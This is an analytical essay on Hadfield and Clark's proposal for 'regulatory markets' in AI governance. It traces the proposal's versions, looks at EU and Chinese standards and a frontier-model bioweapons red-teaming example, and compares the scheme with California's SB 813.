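# Hadfield and Clark's "Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance"

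## The paper and its case against existing AI regulation

Regulatory markets are a proposed system for governing artificial intelligence in which private organisations regulate AI companies and governments regulate those organisations. A government sets the outcomes regulation must achieve, expressed as numbers or principles, and licenses several competing organisations that can show they achieve them. Every company that builds or uses the regulated AI must buy the services of one of these regulators and meet its requirements.

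Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark made this proposal in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* in April 2023. They meant it to add to the tools governments already have and did not expect it to suit every use of AI. Hadfield, an economist and lawyer, was then a professor at the University of Toronto. She was also a senior policy advisor to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2018 to 2023, according to her curriculum vitae (2026). Clark was a founder of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Both companies are obvious candidates for regulation under the scheme. Hadfield has since moved to Johns Hopkins University and, since 2025, has advised Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea. A notice on Fathom's website, titled *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, presents the idea as a joint proposal by Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman that is already before the California legislature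 as a bill, SB 813.

These interests give Hadfield and Clark reasons both to favor and to oppose the scheme. It would put their own firms under compulsory outside supervision, but private organizations would still write the detailed rules. In the later version of the paper, they also hope that people now working at AI companies will leave to found businesses in the new sector.

The proposal exists in three texts, which differ enough that it matters which one a critic is reading. Clark and Hadfield released the first, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, in December 2019, when both listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Its worked example is commercial drones. They reworked it in April 2023, then rewrote that version for the law journal *Jurimetrics* (volume 65, pages 195 to 240). Unlike the main text of the April 2023 version, this 2026 article (listed under 2025 on Hadfield's publication list)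 discusses ChatGPT and works through an example about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability.

All three go back to Hadfield's 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*. Hadfield argues there that people who trade with each other need rules that make their dealings reliable, and that private suppliers can sometimes provide those rules at a profit. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, still treats regulatory markets as a way to produce rules, alongside registers of frontier models and of autonomous AI agents.

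### Kinds of regulation

Hadfield and Clark's argument uses terms from the scholarly literature on regulation, illustrated here with software that ranks job applicants. Under command-and-control regulation, also called prescriptive regulation, the government writes specific rules and punishes breaches. It might, for example, forbid the vendor to feed the software an applicant's postcode. Performance-based regulation sets a required result and lets the company choose the method. The government might set a maximum gap between the rates at which men and women get interviews. Management-based regulation requires the company to study the risks its own software creates, write a plan for handling them and follow that plan, without setting a specific method or result. A government agency or an outside certifier may have to approve the plan.

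Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules. Companies often do this to avoid legislation, so they face a little political pressure, but Hadfield and Clark object that no outsider has formal power to hold them accountable. Regulatory markets fix the required result, as performance-based regulation does, but let the private regulator, rather than the company, choose the method.

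### The case for leaving risk to the companies

Management-based regulation has serious defenders. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum (2025) argue that AI is too varied for the regulatory equivalent of a guardrail, a fixed barrier in a known place, to be realistic. A rule exact enough to bind a medical chatbot would make little sense for a trading algorithm, and next year's systems may resemble neither. They compare management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog move but protects people only if someone holds it firmly. They therefore want human oversight alongside the flexibility, and they still want governments involved.

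The engineers who built a system also know better than any official where it is likely to fail, and their employer has a strong incentive to find the cheapest way to prevent it. Technical standards apply the same reasoning to a whole industry. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, advertises its standards as the work of the people who need them. American policymakers also worried about slowing innovation. In 2020 the White House budget office told agencies to avoid action that "needlessly hampers" AI and to prefer flexible approaches.

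Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, went further and supported full self-regulation: "I would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries." Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* replies that digital platforms have had this arrangement for twenty years, with results that include lost privacy, concentrated markets and the spread of lies. That is a fair answer to Schmidt, but it does not apply to Coglianese and Crum, who would make risk management a legal duty.

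### Two deficits

Hadfield and Clark accept much of this case, including the claim about expertise, but they object to how governments have acted on it. In April 2023 they compared the European Union's proposed AI Act with the policies of the United States and the United Kingdom. The proposal banned a few uses outright, such as social scoring. For high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and medical devices, it required a risk-management system, data-quality practices, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Most providers of these systems could certify their own compliance. The US and the UK left AI to the existing regulator of each sector and encouraged voluntary standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology described its risk framework as "not a compliance mechanism".

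These positions are more similar than the politics suggest. In all three, the company identifies its own risks and decides how to manage them, though the EU requires this and the other two recommend it. None of them specifies how much risk is too much.

Human oversight is the clearest example of the difficulty. The Act requires it but leaves open what people should oversee, when, and how. Hadfield and Clark cite research showing that even experts can over-trust AI recommendations, and some evidence suggests that people trust a faulty recommendation more when the model has been explained to them. A company could therefore add a human reviewer, provide explanations of the model, and satisfy an auditor, yet end up making worse decisions.

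This lack of detailed, workable requirements is the technical deficit, which Hadfield and Clark attribute to legislators and officials knowing too little about the systems to write anything more exact. They conflate setting a standard with measuring whether a system meets it. A parliament needs no engineering knowledge to choose how large a gap between men and women a hiring tool may produce. But nobody, inside or outside government, has a settled method for measuring whether a human reviewer really controls a system. The proposal itself depends on this distinction, because governments would set the outcomes and private regulators would choose only the methods. It could not start if governments were unable to choose an acceptable level of bias.

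The exceptions Hadfield and Clark cite suggest that governments can decide where to draw a line when they want to. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own products ahead of their competitors', and its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one alternative to algorithmic recommendations. Hadfield and Clark praise legislators for drawing these lines but take no view on whether the lines are in the right place.

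For AI in general, governments leave the missing detail to private standard-setting organisations such as ISO and the engineers' association IEEE, whose committees write technical standards. Most of the experts on ISO's committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. Consumer groups may join, but few can pay someone to attend full time. ISO also charges for its standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards available in the summer of 2022, under a licence that forbade sharing copies. They call the outcome a democratic deficit, because private bodies that do not answer to the public make choices about public values.

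Hadfield and Clark argue that fairer membership would not solve the problem, because many of the questions are not for engineers to answer. Engineers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries standardised screw threads and steel rails so that parts would fit and buyers could compare, and the public had little at stake beyond a working market. Steam boilers did kill people on riverboats, but everyone wanted to prevent explosions, so Hadfield and Clark see no need for democratic oversight of the boiler safety standards that the Franklin Institute, a private body, produced in 1836. The example supports their argument less than they suggest. Congress had to legislate on steamboats in 1838 and again in 1852, the second time with federal inspectors, because agreement about the goal did not make owners pay for safe boilers.

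Hadfield and Clark use bias as their example of a question that engineers should not settle. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report that ISO published in November 2021, sorts the sources of bias in AI systems into human cognitive bias, bias in data and bias from engineering decisions. It also describes statistical measures of bias and ways to treat it. Such measures can conflict, and the choice between them can't be made by calculation. Suppose a lender's software approves exactly those applicants who would repay, and 80 in 100 of one group would repay but only 40 in 100 of another. The software is fair by one common measure because it makes no errors about either group, but unfair by another because it approves one group at twice the rate of the other. Hadfield and Clark point out that elsewhere in the economy, societies handle discrimination through legal ideas such as intent and disparate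 impact (a practice that looks neutral but falls harder on one group). They leave the judgment to specialised regulators, judges and juries, who may weigh statistics along with other considerations.

However, the example supports a slightly different point from the one Hadfield and Clark want to make. An ISO technical report provides information but contains no requirements and sets no limit, so a company that follows TR 24027 still picks its own measure and its own tolerance. The engineers on the committee have passed the decision back to the firm more than they have taken it away from the public. The same is largely true of ISO/IEC 42001, which the 2026 article also discusses. A company can be certified under that standard for how it organises its management of AI, however well or badly its systems perform.

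### Disrupting regulation itself

Hadfield and Clark also make a broader claim, which they develop most fully in April 2023, that AI disrupts regulation itself. Most AI laws treat AI as a new product, listing the harms it might do and guarding against them. But companies can use AI in producing almost any good or service, so it also disrupts rules that nobody wrote with AI in mind.

Hadfield and Clark use health care as their example. Governments license doctors, approve drugs and devices before sale, and let injured patients sue, and each of these practices rests on assumptions that AI can break. Drug approval rules were developed for trials on people, and it isn't obvious how a regulator would apply them to a simulated trial. Regulators approve devices on the assumption that they won't change afterward, but some AI devices keep learning in use. Patients who sue have to show that someone's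 negligence caused the harm, which is difficult when the system behaved in a way its designers could not foresee. Licensing rules for doctors balance the cost of training against the competence it produces, and AI may change both. A list of AI harms would miss most of these problems, because all of them can arise even when the AI is not defective.

The problem is real, but regulators have been better able to respond to it than the argument implies. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that some agencies for medical devices, cars and air traffic have begun to rethink their methods. In December 2022, before the April 2023 text, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a maker's plan for future changes along with the device, so that updates within the plan need no new application. The provision covers only changes that the maker can describe in advance, but it lets an ordinary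 agency regulate devices that change after approval under an ordinary statute.

The 2026 article reduces the health care argument to a short passage on the benefits of regulatory markets. Other writers continue to make the general claim. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) uses it as a reason to look for adaptable regulation, and treats regulatory markets as one possible structure for it, within a range of policies from complete self-governance to government mandates with punishments.

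### The diagnosis in 2026

The EU has had three more years to supply the missing detail. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is far more specific than the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess named dangers, including loss of human control, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons. They must also state in advance what level of risk they would accept and why, but the code still leaves each company to propose that level itself.

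For high-risk systems, the detail is to come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks a finished standard against the Act and, if the two match, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the listed standard is then presumed to comply with the Act. Companies may show compliance in other ways, though few will want to give up this presumption. Hadfield and Clark wrote in April 2023 that the EU would require compliance with such standards, which is not strictly correct.

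The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, supports the paper's claim of a technical deficit. The Act left the level of acceptable risk open, and the draft standard leaves it to the company. According to the scope note in *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The text may still change, as DIN held its public enquiry on the draft as recently as September to November 2026. A companion standard, EN 18286, which sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, is further along. Its approval vote closed in June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

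Europe's record on democratic accountability is more mixed. Hadfield and Clark complained that the public cannot review or comment on ISO's standards. European drafts do go out for comment, and Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner and liaison organisations on the AI committee, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and a network of equality bodies. The Commission, a public authority, also has the final say on whether a standard earns the presumption of conformity. But ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the risk-management draft went to the Commission before the public enquiry, and DIN sells the German and English text from €173.40. In October 2025 the standards bodies also decided, to save time, that an AI standard could skip its final vote after a positive enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN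 and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version, so a standard can be published with a flaw that a trade union has correctly identified.

China is a harder case for Hadfield and Clark's argument. In April 2023 they set it aside as a state-capitalist economy whose government has more control over industry than democratic governments do. In the 2026 article, they report that China's standard for generative AI contains numerical tests. A national technical committee issued the standard in 2024. It requires a provider to ask its model at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

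China's standard shows that a state can write requirements that developers can test, so ignorance of the technology cannot fully explain why Western governments have written so few. But a pass rate depends on who wrote the questions, and it is weak evidence about harm in use. The standard's list of risks also begins with content that violates "core socialist values", a choice that no freely elected body made. Hadfield and Clark want governments that answer to voters to set equally testable numerical targets, and private regulators to compete to find methods of meeting them.

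## How licensed private regulators would work, and what changed from 2019

Hadfield and Clark distinguish three kinds of participant in a regulatory market: the government; the private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits; and the targets, which are the organisations that build or use the AI. They follow a few examples through every stage of the process. Self-driving cars are the easiest example to understand, because people roughly agree on what counts as a crash.

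### Outcomes, licences and contracts

Suppose a transport ministry wants to regulate self-driving cars in this way. It would first set the outcomes it wants. Some would be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate or a limit on the congestion the cars cause. Others would be principles, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Hadfield and Clark rely on public officials setting these outcomes to fix the democratic deficit.

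Principles leave more room for argument than specific rules do. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, illustrate this with plants growing beside a railway. A rule could prohibit plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or it could require them to stay at least three feet from the track. An inspector needs only a tape measure to enforce the three-foot rule but has to use judgment about a fire hazard, and public confidence in road safety is an even vaguer standard.

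An organisation that wants to regulate car companies then applies to the ministry for a licence. It has to show that its methods can achieve the outcomes, and the ministry evaluates them before deciding. The ministry licenses several applicants so that car companies can choose between regulators.

The law has to require each car company to sign a contract with one of these regulators and pay for its services. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of regulatory markets, assumes a government strong enough to stop companies from deploying advanced AI without a regulator. The regulator's authority to impose requirements and collect fines comes partly from the contract and partly from the government. Clark and Hadfield went further in 2019 and suggested that private regulators might also revoke licences to operate. A car company that finds its regulator slow or expensive can move to another,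 although none of the three texts explains whether it could do so while it still owes a fine.

### Regulatory technology

Private regulators could work much as government agencies do, by writing rules, checking on companies and punishing breaches. Hadfield and Clark hope private regulators will be more inventive and build regulatory technology, meaning tools that monitor, test or shape what a company or its systems do. Many of these tools would use AI.

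In the car example, the regulator requires companies to give it access to the data their vehicles produce. It uses machine learning to search the data for driving behaviour that raises the risk of an accident above a threshold it sets itself. This lets it act before anything shows up in the ministry's accident figures. When it finds such behaviour, it may tell the company and demand a risk assessment. It may also develop a tool for changing the car's algorithms or data sources directly. Few inspectors have had that much control over a product, and the regulator would be partly responsible for a crash after such a change.

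Private regulators could also decide how much freedom to leave their clients. Hadfield and Clark imagine a private regulator for banks that protects customers through differential privacy, a family of techniques that add random noise to an analysis so that it reveals little about any one person. The regulator could prescribe the algorithm, or it could let each bank propose a technique for the regulator to test.

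Hadfield and Clark think only a market can attract enough money and engineers to build tools for regulating AI. In 2019 they noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in its 2017 fiscal year, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. They also expected companies to share data more readily with a private regulator, under contract, than with a government that might misuse it. Finance already has regulatory technology, but they note in the 2026 article that vendors there mostly turn existing legal rules into software.

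Private regulators would find it harder to fund research than Alphabet, which could spend so much because its advertising business was very profitable. They would depend on fees from companies that are legally required to buy regulatory services, and competition would push those fees down. For the scheme to work, regulators would have to keep prices low enough to satisfy these companies and still earn enough profit to pay for research.

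### Auditing the regulators

After granting the licences, the ministry would track accidents and congestion and try to work out how much a particular regulator had contributed to any excess. In banking, officials would check random samples of transactions for money laundering. For drones, they would attack the software themselves to test the regulator's procedures.

If a regulator fails, the ministry can suspend, revoke or attach conditions to its licence. This threat is believable only if other regulators can take over that regulator's clients. Hadfield and Clark therefore want governments to make switching easy and, where necessary, to limit each regulator's share of the market.

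Hadfield and Clark say that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, meaning how well a regulator achieves the public goals. Every licensed regulator has to achieve the outcomes set by the government, so a car company could choose a regulator that achieves the required level of safety for less money or with less disruption, but not one with a laxer standard.

That is true only if the ministry can tell when a regulator fails to achieve the required outcome. A regulator can cut its costs by finding a better method or by checking less carefully, and its clients may be happy with either.

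Crashes are fairly easy to count. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. A ministry could set a limit between those two figures and confirm that Waymo was well below it.

Comparing regulators is harder. At Waymo's rate, a regulator whose clients drove 50 million miles would have about 64 crashes. A competitor whose clients crashed twice as often would have 128, too large a difference to attribute to chance. But a competitor whose clients crashed 10 percent more often would have about 70, and chance alone often produces a gap of six. The ministry would therefore catch terrible regulators but miss slightly lax ones, which price competition seems more likely to produce.

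Deaths are much rarer than crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. Competition requires several regulators, but each additional one divides the available miles further, so accurate measurement would be easier with one or two.

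Where a regulator's clients operate can also affect its record. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to Waymo's overall record. A regulator whose clients drove mostly in Austin might look careless for reasons that had little to do with its methods. A regulator with a single large client would have no record separate from that company's.

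Coglianese and colleagues note that an agency can measure smoke from a chimney continuously, but has to use a model to predict the risk of a rare disaster, such as a nuclear accident. If the agency must also approve the model, it is again supervising methods, which regulatory markets would leave to the private regulator.

Governments can also choose the wrong outcome. Cary Coglianese gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). American regulators once required medicine containers that were hard for children to open. Adults struggled with them too, so many left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. A ministry that limited only accidents might likewise get cars that drive so slowly they hold up traffic. That is a good reason to limit congestion too, but officials can do so only if they foresee the problem.

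Companies also cheat, as Coglianese shows with Volkswagen, which evaded American limits on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years. Clark and Hadfield cited the same scandal in 2019, mistakenly naming Volvo, as evidence that private companies can outspend public regulators. The scandal supports their case for investing in regulatory technology, but it is awkward for the rest of their scheme. The Environmental Protection Agency had already set a numerical outcome and was checking whether companies achieved it, which is what they ask governments to do.

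### What is new in the model

Hadfield and Clark's central innovation, as they describe it, is that a private regulator chooses the method instead of the company. Coglianese and colleagues report that performance standards can be expensive for small firms, which have to search for a way to comply, and that some firms would prefer a regulator to tell them exactly what to do. A private regulator could do the search once and spread the cost over all its clients, an advantage Hadfield and Clark could have made more of. The drawback is that a company with a better idea of its own would have to persuade its regulator or find another one, so the scheme may look to companies like prescriptive regulation with a choice of regulator.

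Hadfield and Clark also build on a theory of regulatory intermediaries. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, observe that scholars usually describe regulation as a relationship between a regulator and a target. Their own model adds an intermediary, which may provide expertise, monitor the target or help the public trust it. Auditing firms, fair-trade organisations and independent public bodies can all be intermediaries.

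Standards bodies and certifiers already act as intermediaries in AI governance, but Hadfield and Clark propose a different role for intermediaries. An ordinary auditor checks a company against requirements that someone else has written, whereas a private regulator would both write and enforce the requirements. Hadfield and Clark also want private regulators to compete for customers, in the hope that investors will pay to develop better regulatory methods.

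### Seven regulators in three countries

Hadfield and Clark intend these markets to cross borders. Their April 2023 example is commercial facial recognition, which governments want to work similarly for different demographic groups. In the example, seven private regulators offer three methods of ensuring this, and each of three countries decides which regulators to license.

| Regulators | Method | Country A | Country B | Country C |
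|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Audit the training data to see whether it represents all groups | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Run statistical tests on samples of the system's work in use | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| 7 | Ask panels of people, like juries, whether test cases show fair treatment | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

Company X hires Regulator 1 and has to satisfy only that regulator's audit of its training data to sell in Countries A and B. Company Y hires Regulator 4, whose statistical tests all three countries accept, so it can sell in all of them. Company Z hires Regulator 7 and can sell in Countries A and C. If Country B's market is worth the expense, Company Z can also hire Regulator 6.

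Each country still sets its own demographic goals. Company Y might have to pass slightly different tests in each of the three countries, but it would deal with one regulator and one general approach.

The countries do not need a treaty for this. Hadfield and Clark contrast this approach with the attempt to harmonise rules for medical devices, which began in 1992 and failed after about twenty years, largely because governments could not coordinate the necessary legal changes. In a regulatory market, each government decides only whom to license, and it can reverse that decision later. A poorer country could also save money by relying on a richer one's oversight. In the 2026 article, they concede that lobbying by Company Z might push Country B to accept Regulator 7, though Country B would keep the legal right to refuse.

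Companies save more work when more countries license the same regulators. If every country licensed different ones, a company would need a separate regulator for each market and would be little better off than it is now.

Country C rejects Regulators 1 to 3 because of their methods. This is sensible, since a system trained on representative data may still make more mistakes about some groups than others. If C could reliably measure how well a system works for each group, it would have no reason to care whether the regulator relied on training data, statistics or a jury. Instead, its officials must understand the methods well enough to judge them, which is a problem because officials' lack of technical knowledge was part of the case for private regulators.

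### The 2019 paper and the April 2023 text

Most of the mechanism dates from 2019. In April 2023 Hadfield and Clark repeated the three actors, the licensing rules and the examples of cars, banks and drones almost word for word. One of the few changes is that the regulator of drones with facial recognition now also checks their accuracy across demographic groups.

Hadfield and Clark changed the surrounding argument much more. The 2019 paper is about AI safety and begins with the misuse of powerful systems and with systems that pursue goals people did not intend. The April 2023 text is about governing AI in general, and adds the technical and democratic deficits, the survey of existing laws and the seven-regulator example. The 2019 paper already called for global markets but gave only a brief example, in which an imaginary company called Search Oversight Inc. might regulate Google's search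 results in many countries while a different firm regulated Microsoft's Bing.

Hadfield and Clark also reduced the 2019 version's long case studies of earlier private regulation to brief mentions and removed its worked example about commercial drones. That example deals with adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an image or a physical scene so that an AI system misreads it. In one demonstration, an image classifier recognised a panda, then labelled an almost identical picture a gibbon with near certainty.

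The government in this example requires companies that sell or use drones to hire a regulator that protects against such attacks. Before deployment, the regulator could test its clients' models against a set of attacks it keeps secret from them. Training a model to resist attacks is expensive and can make a drone worse at its job, so regulators would compete to reduce both the expense and the loss of performance.

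The 2019 paper describes some parts of licensing in more detail than the later text. A drone safety regulator's first licence might cover only how well one class of models resists attack. The regulator could later apply to cover more kinds of model, or other aspects of drone safety. Individual cities might issue the licences, and San Francisco could accept a regulator that Los Angeles had already approved. Officials could judge a regulator by how often attacks succeeded on drones in use, and by audits and case studies.

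In both the 2019 and April 2023 versions, the government could also cap each regulator's share of the market. Under the 2019 version, when a company switched regulators, the old one might have to transfer the company's test sets and results to the new one. The 2023 version keeps only the general aim of making it cheap to switch. The 2019 rule would help with that, but a regulator that has to give its tests to a competitor has less reason to spend money on good ones.

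The drone example also departs from the claim that regulators don't compete on quality. Clark and Hadfield suggest that regulators might publish figures comparing their safety improvements with their competitors'. They also suggest that governments could encourage higher standards by offering a regulator temporary exclusive access to part of the market. Both measures would give regulators a reason to do better than their licences require, which the general model does not provide.

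Clark and Hadfield then explained how a government could run a pilot. The government would set up an oversight body, preferably a new one, and pass a law that either set the outcomes or let the body set them under general principles. The law would also authorise the licensing of regulators and require drone companies to hire one, and it would probably have to override other rules on the same subject. The oversight body would collect data on whether the regulation worked and whether regulators really competed, and the government could use the pilot to finalise the law.

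If legislators did nothing, a consortium of drone companies could set the criteria and approve regulators, planning to hand oversight to a public agency once the system was shown to work. Companies might volunteer because public safety certification would help them sell drones. Even the members' safety teams could apply to become regulators, under rules on independence and confidentiality. The democratic-deficit argument that Hadfield and Clark added in April 2023 makes this route hard to defend, because the regulated companies would choose the outcomes and only their own promise would commit them to giving up that power later.

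## Frontier models: the bioweapons testing example and the laws of 2026

The cars, banks and drones in the earlier examples all use AI built for a particular job. Hadfield and Clark first worked through an example about general-purpose models in the 2026 article. The April 2023 paper appeared about four months after ChatGPT, but its main text mentions large generative models mostly as a sign of how fast AI was improving.

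Hadfield and Clark point out that the engineers who build a large language model cannot test it for every use, while the businesses that build on it may know too little about its design to see how it could go wrong. Their definition of a target covers both, but they do not say which should hire the regulator.

In the 2026 article, Hadfield and Clark use the reaction to ChatGPT to argue that society spends billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools for governing it. They cite an estimate by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that only two percent of AI research concerns safety, and a call from leading researchers, including Hadfield, to give safety a third of research funding. The article also discusses the rivalry between the United States and China in more detail and includes the biological weapons example.

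Hadfield and Clark added that example sometime between April 2023 and publication. Hadfield's curriculum vitae (2024) lists the article as already accepted by *Jurimetrics* that April, but they kept revising it, since it cites a July 2024 news report about Boeing.

### Red teaming as a compulsory service

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or produce harmful output. AI companies already do this before they release a model, sometimes with outside help. In Hadfield and Clark's example, a developer would have to buy red teaming from a licensed private regulator. The example covers only the danger that a frontier model might help a non-state actor, such as a terrorist group, make a biological weapon.

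The government starts by announcing when it will license regulators and when every developer of a frontier model must have a contract with one. Early notice is important because the industry hardly exists yet. If investors know that developers must hire a regulator by a certain date, they have a reason to fund a testing company before it has customers. They lose that reason if they expect the government to postpone the date.

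The required outcome is a principle rather than a numerical threshold. An applicant must show that its testing can give "high confidence" that a model does not help non-state actors make biological weapons, and a group of experts judges whether it has. The experts review the regulators' methods repeatedly and refine the test as they learn more, much as courts have worked out the meaning of "reasonable care" case by case.

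Hadfield and Clark expect the first regulators to come from the non-profit research groups that already evaluate models. Some would raise much more money from donors, on the scale of OpenAI's funding when it began in 2015. Others would become companies and look for investors. Hadfield and Clark note that a non-profit can compete hard for business, as universities and hospitals do. But OpenAI needed far more money than donors were giving and set up a commercial arm in 2019 to raise it, which makes it an awkward precedent.

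The experts will have trouble interpreting "help", because even a biology textbook helps. They would have to decide how much more help a model may give than a library and a search engine already do. That is a decision about how much risk the public should bear, and Hadfield and Clark object when the engineers on ISO's committees make such decisions. A government panel is easier to hold to account than an ISO committee, but elected officials could set this baseline themselves, and Hadfield and Clark's argument implies that they should.

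### Measuring a catastrophe that has not happened

A government that licenses a bad regulator of frontier models will probably see no sign of its mistake, whereas a transport ministry that does the same will eventually see it in crash figures.

Suppose the models tested by a careful regulator have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a biological attack, and those tested by a lax one have a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of five years without an attack is 99.5 percent under the careful regulator and about 95 percent under the lax one. An official who initially thought a regulator was equally likely to be careful or lax would be only about 51 percent sure it was careful after five years without an attack. Ruling out the higher risk with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 years without an attack.

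Even after an attack, investigators would need time to find out whether a model had helped, which model it was, and whether the attackers could have managed without it. The government could then revoke the regulator's licence, but the harm would already be done.

So the government has to base the licence on expert judgement of the regulator's methods, as Country C did in the facial recognition example. Hadfield and Clark concede in the 2026 article that governments would still need more technical experts of their own, though they think private regulators would ease that problem. In the bioweapons example, private regulators seem to help only a little, because the government's experts must understand the tests well enough to say whether they justify high confidence.

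Hadfield and Clark's texts suggest a partial answer. They argue that several regulators give the government several sources of data and expertise, and that each regulator has a reason to expose a competitor's failures. A government could therefore have two regulators test the same model. If one found a danger that the other had missed, officials would learn something about both without waiting for an attack. The government would probably have to order and pay for the second test, since a developer needs only one regulator. Both regulators might also miss the same danger. Even so, comparing their results would provide better evidence than a count of attacks that stays at zero.

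A public agency that tested models itself would find it just as hard to prove that it had prevented a catastrophe. But a private regulator, unlike an agency, might lose customers by being thorough, and the government would have no accident figures to show that a cheaper competitor was doing worse work.

### A market with very few customers

Hadfield and Clark say that competition among regulators may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Each regulator needs several clients, and it will keep investing in better methods only if it could lose them. Between three and a dozen companies build frontier models, depending on how "frontier" is defined. With ten developers and five regulators, the average regulator would have two clients and would lose about half its income if one left.

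The small number of frontier developers also weakens one of the arguments for the scheme. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. That would greatly reduce the government's work in a field like hiring software. But supervising five regulators to reach ten frontier developers would reduce it very little, and the government might prefer to deal with the developers directly.

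Hadfield and Clark expect a global market, in which regulators could work in many countries at once, to support more regulators and make monopoly less likely. This is convincing for facial recognition, where a new country may bring new vendors. But frontier developers already sell in most of the world, so a regulator licensed in a twentieth country would mostly find the same companies there. The main exceptions are the Chinese developers, and it is hard to imagine the United States and China trusting the same regulator to test models for biological weapons risks.

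Letting each country choose which regulators to license works when the harm stays within its borders. If a country accepts a biased facial recognition system, its own residents suffer most of the consequences. But if it accepts a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, people everywhere are at risk, so other countries have good reason to want a say. Hadfield and Clark allow that global standards might emerge as a condition of access to global markets. They compare this to China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, which required China to change its state-owned enterprises and its protection of intellectual property, though they note that people still dispute how durable those changes were.

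Hadfield and Clark's other reply is to limit market share. If there were six developers of similar size and no regulator could serve more than a third of them, the market would have at least three regulators. But the limit would not add clients, and three regulators with two clients each might not earn enough to fund the research that justifies having a market.

Hadfield and Clark could have said more about another answer, which is to let regulators sell other services. Like the drone regulators of 2019, a firm that tests frontier models for biological risks could widen its licence to cover other dangers, or regulate the many businesses that adapt those models for their own products. Its income would then depend less on a handful of developers.

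In the 2026 article, Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments will struggle to regulate bad actors as powerful models spread, including models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. This is a serious concession in the bioweapons example, because a terrorist group would look for the least protected model that was capable enough, wherever it came from. Hadfield and Clark say this problem needs additional tools and cite a proposal Hadfield co-wrote for a national registry of large models.

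### California's SB 813

The proposal has led to a law, although a much weaker one than Hadfield and Clark describe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, creates a class of approved AI auditors called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out how auditors apply, qualify and can lose their status.

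SB 813 has documented links to Hadfield and Clark's paper. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, which Hadfield advises, as the bill's source. Fathom lists the regulatory markets paper among its inspirations in *Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, its comments to the state's expert group on frontier models. On her website, Hadfield describes the IVO model as "a concrete instantiation" of the approach.

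The largest difference is that SB 813 expressly does not require companies that develop, deploy or operate AI to hire an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework "voluntary", and Fathom had voluntary certification in mind from early on. An earlier California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does require large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, but they can decide whether to have an IVO check it.

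The state doesn't set the outcomes either. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency considers whether the applicant has enough expertise and independence. SB 813 contains no equivalent of the "high confidence" principle for biological weapons, or of a maximum accident rate. The agency must convene working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. It must report their findings to the legislature, which could use them to set outcomes later. For now, an IVO can choose both what to measure and how, so SB 813 lacks the part of Hadfield and Clark's scheme that was designed to fix the democratic deficit.

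SB 813 comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's model in making an IVO's status revocable. When the agency writes its procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO, it must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity. These factors all concern how the IVO does its work. In Hadfield and Clark's model, regulators would also lose their licences for failing to achieve the required public outcome, but California has not set one.

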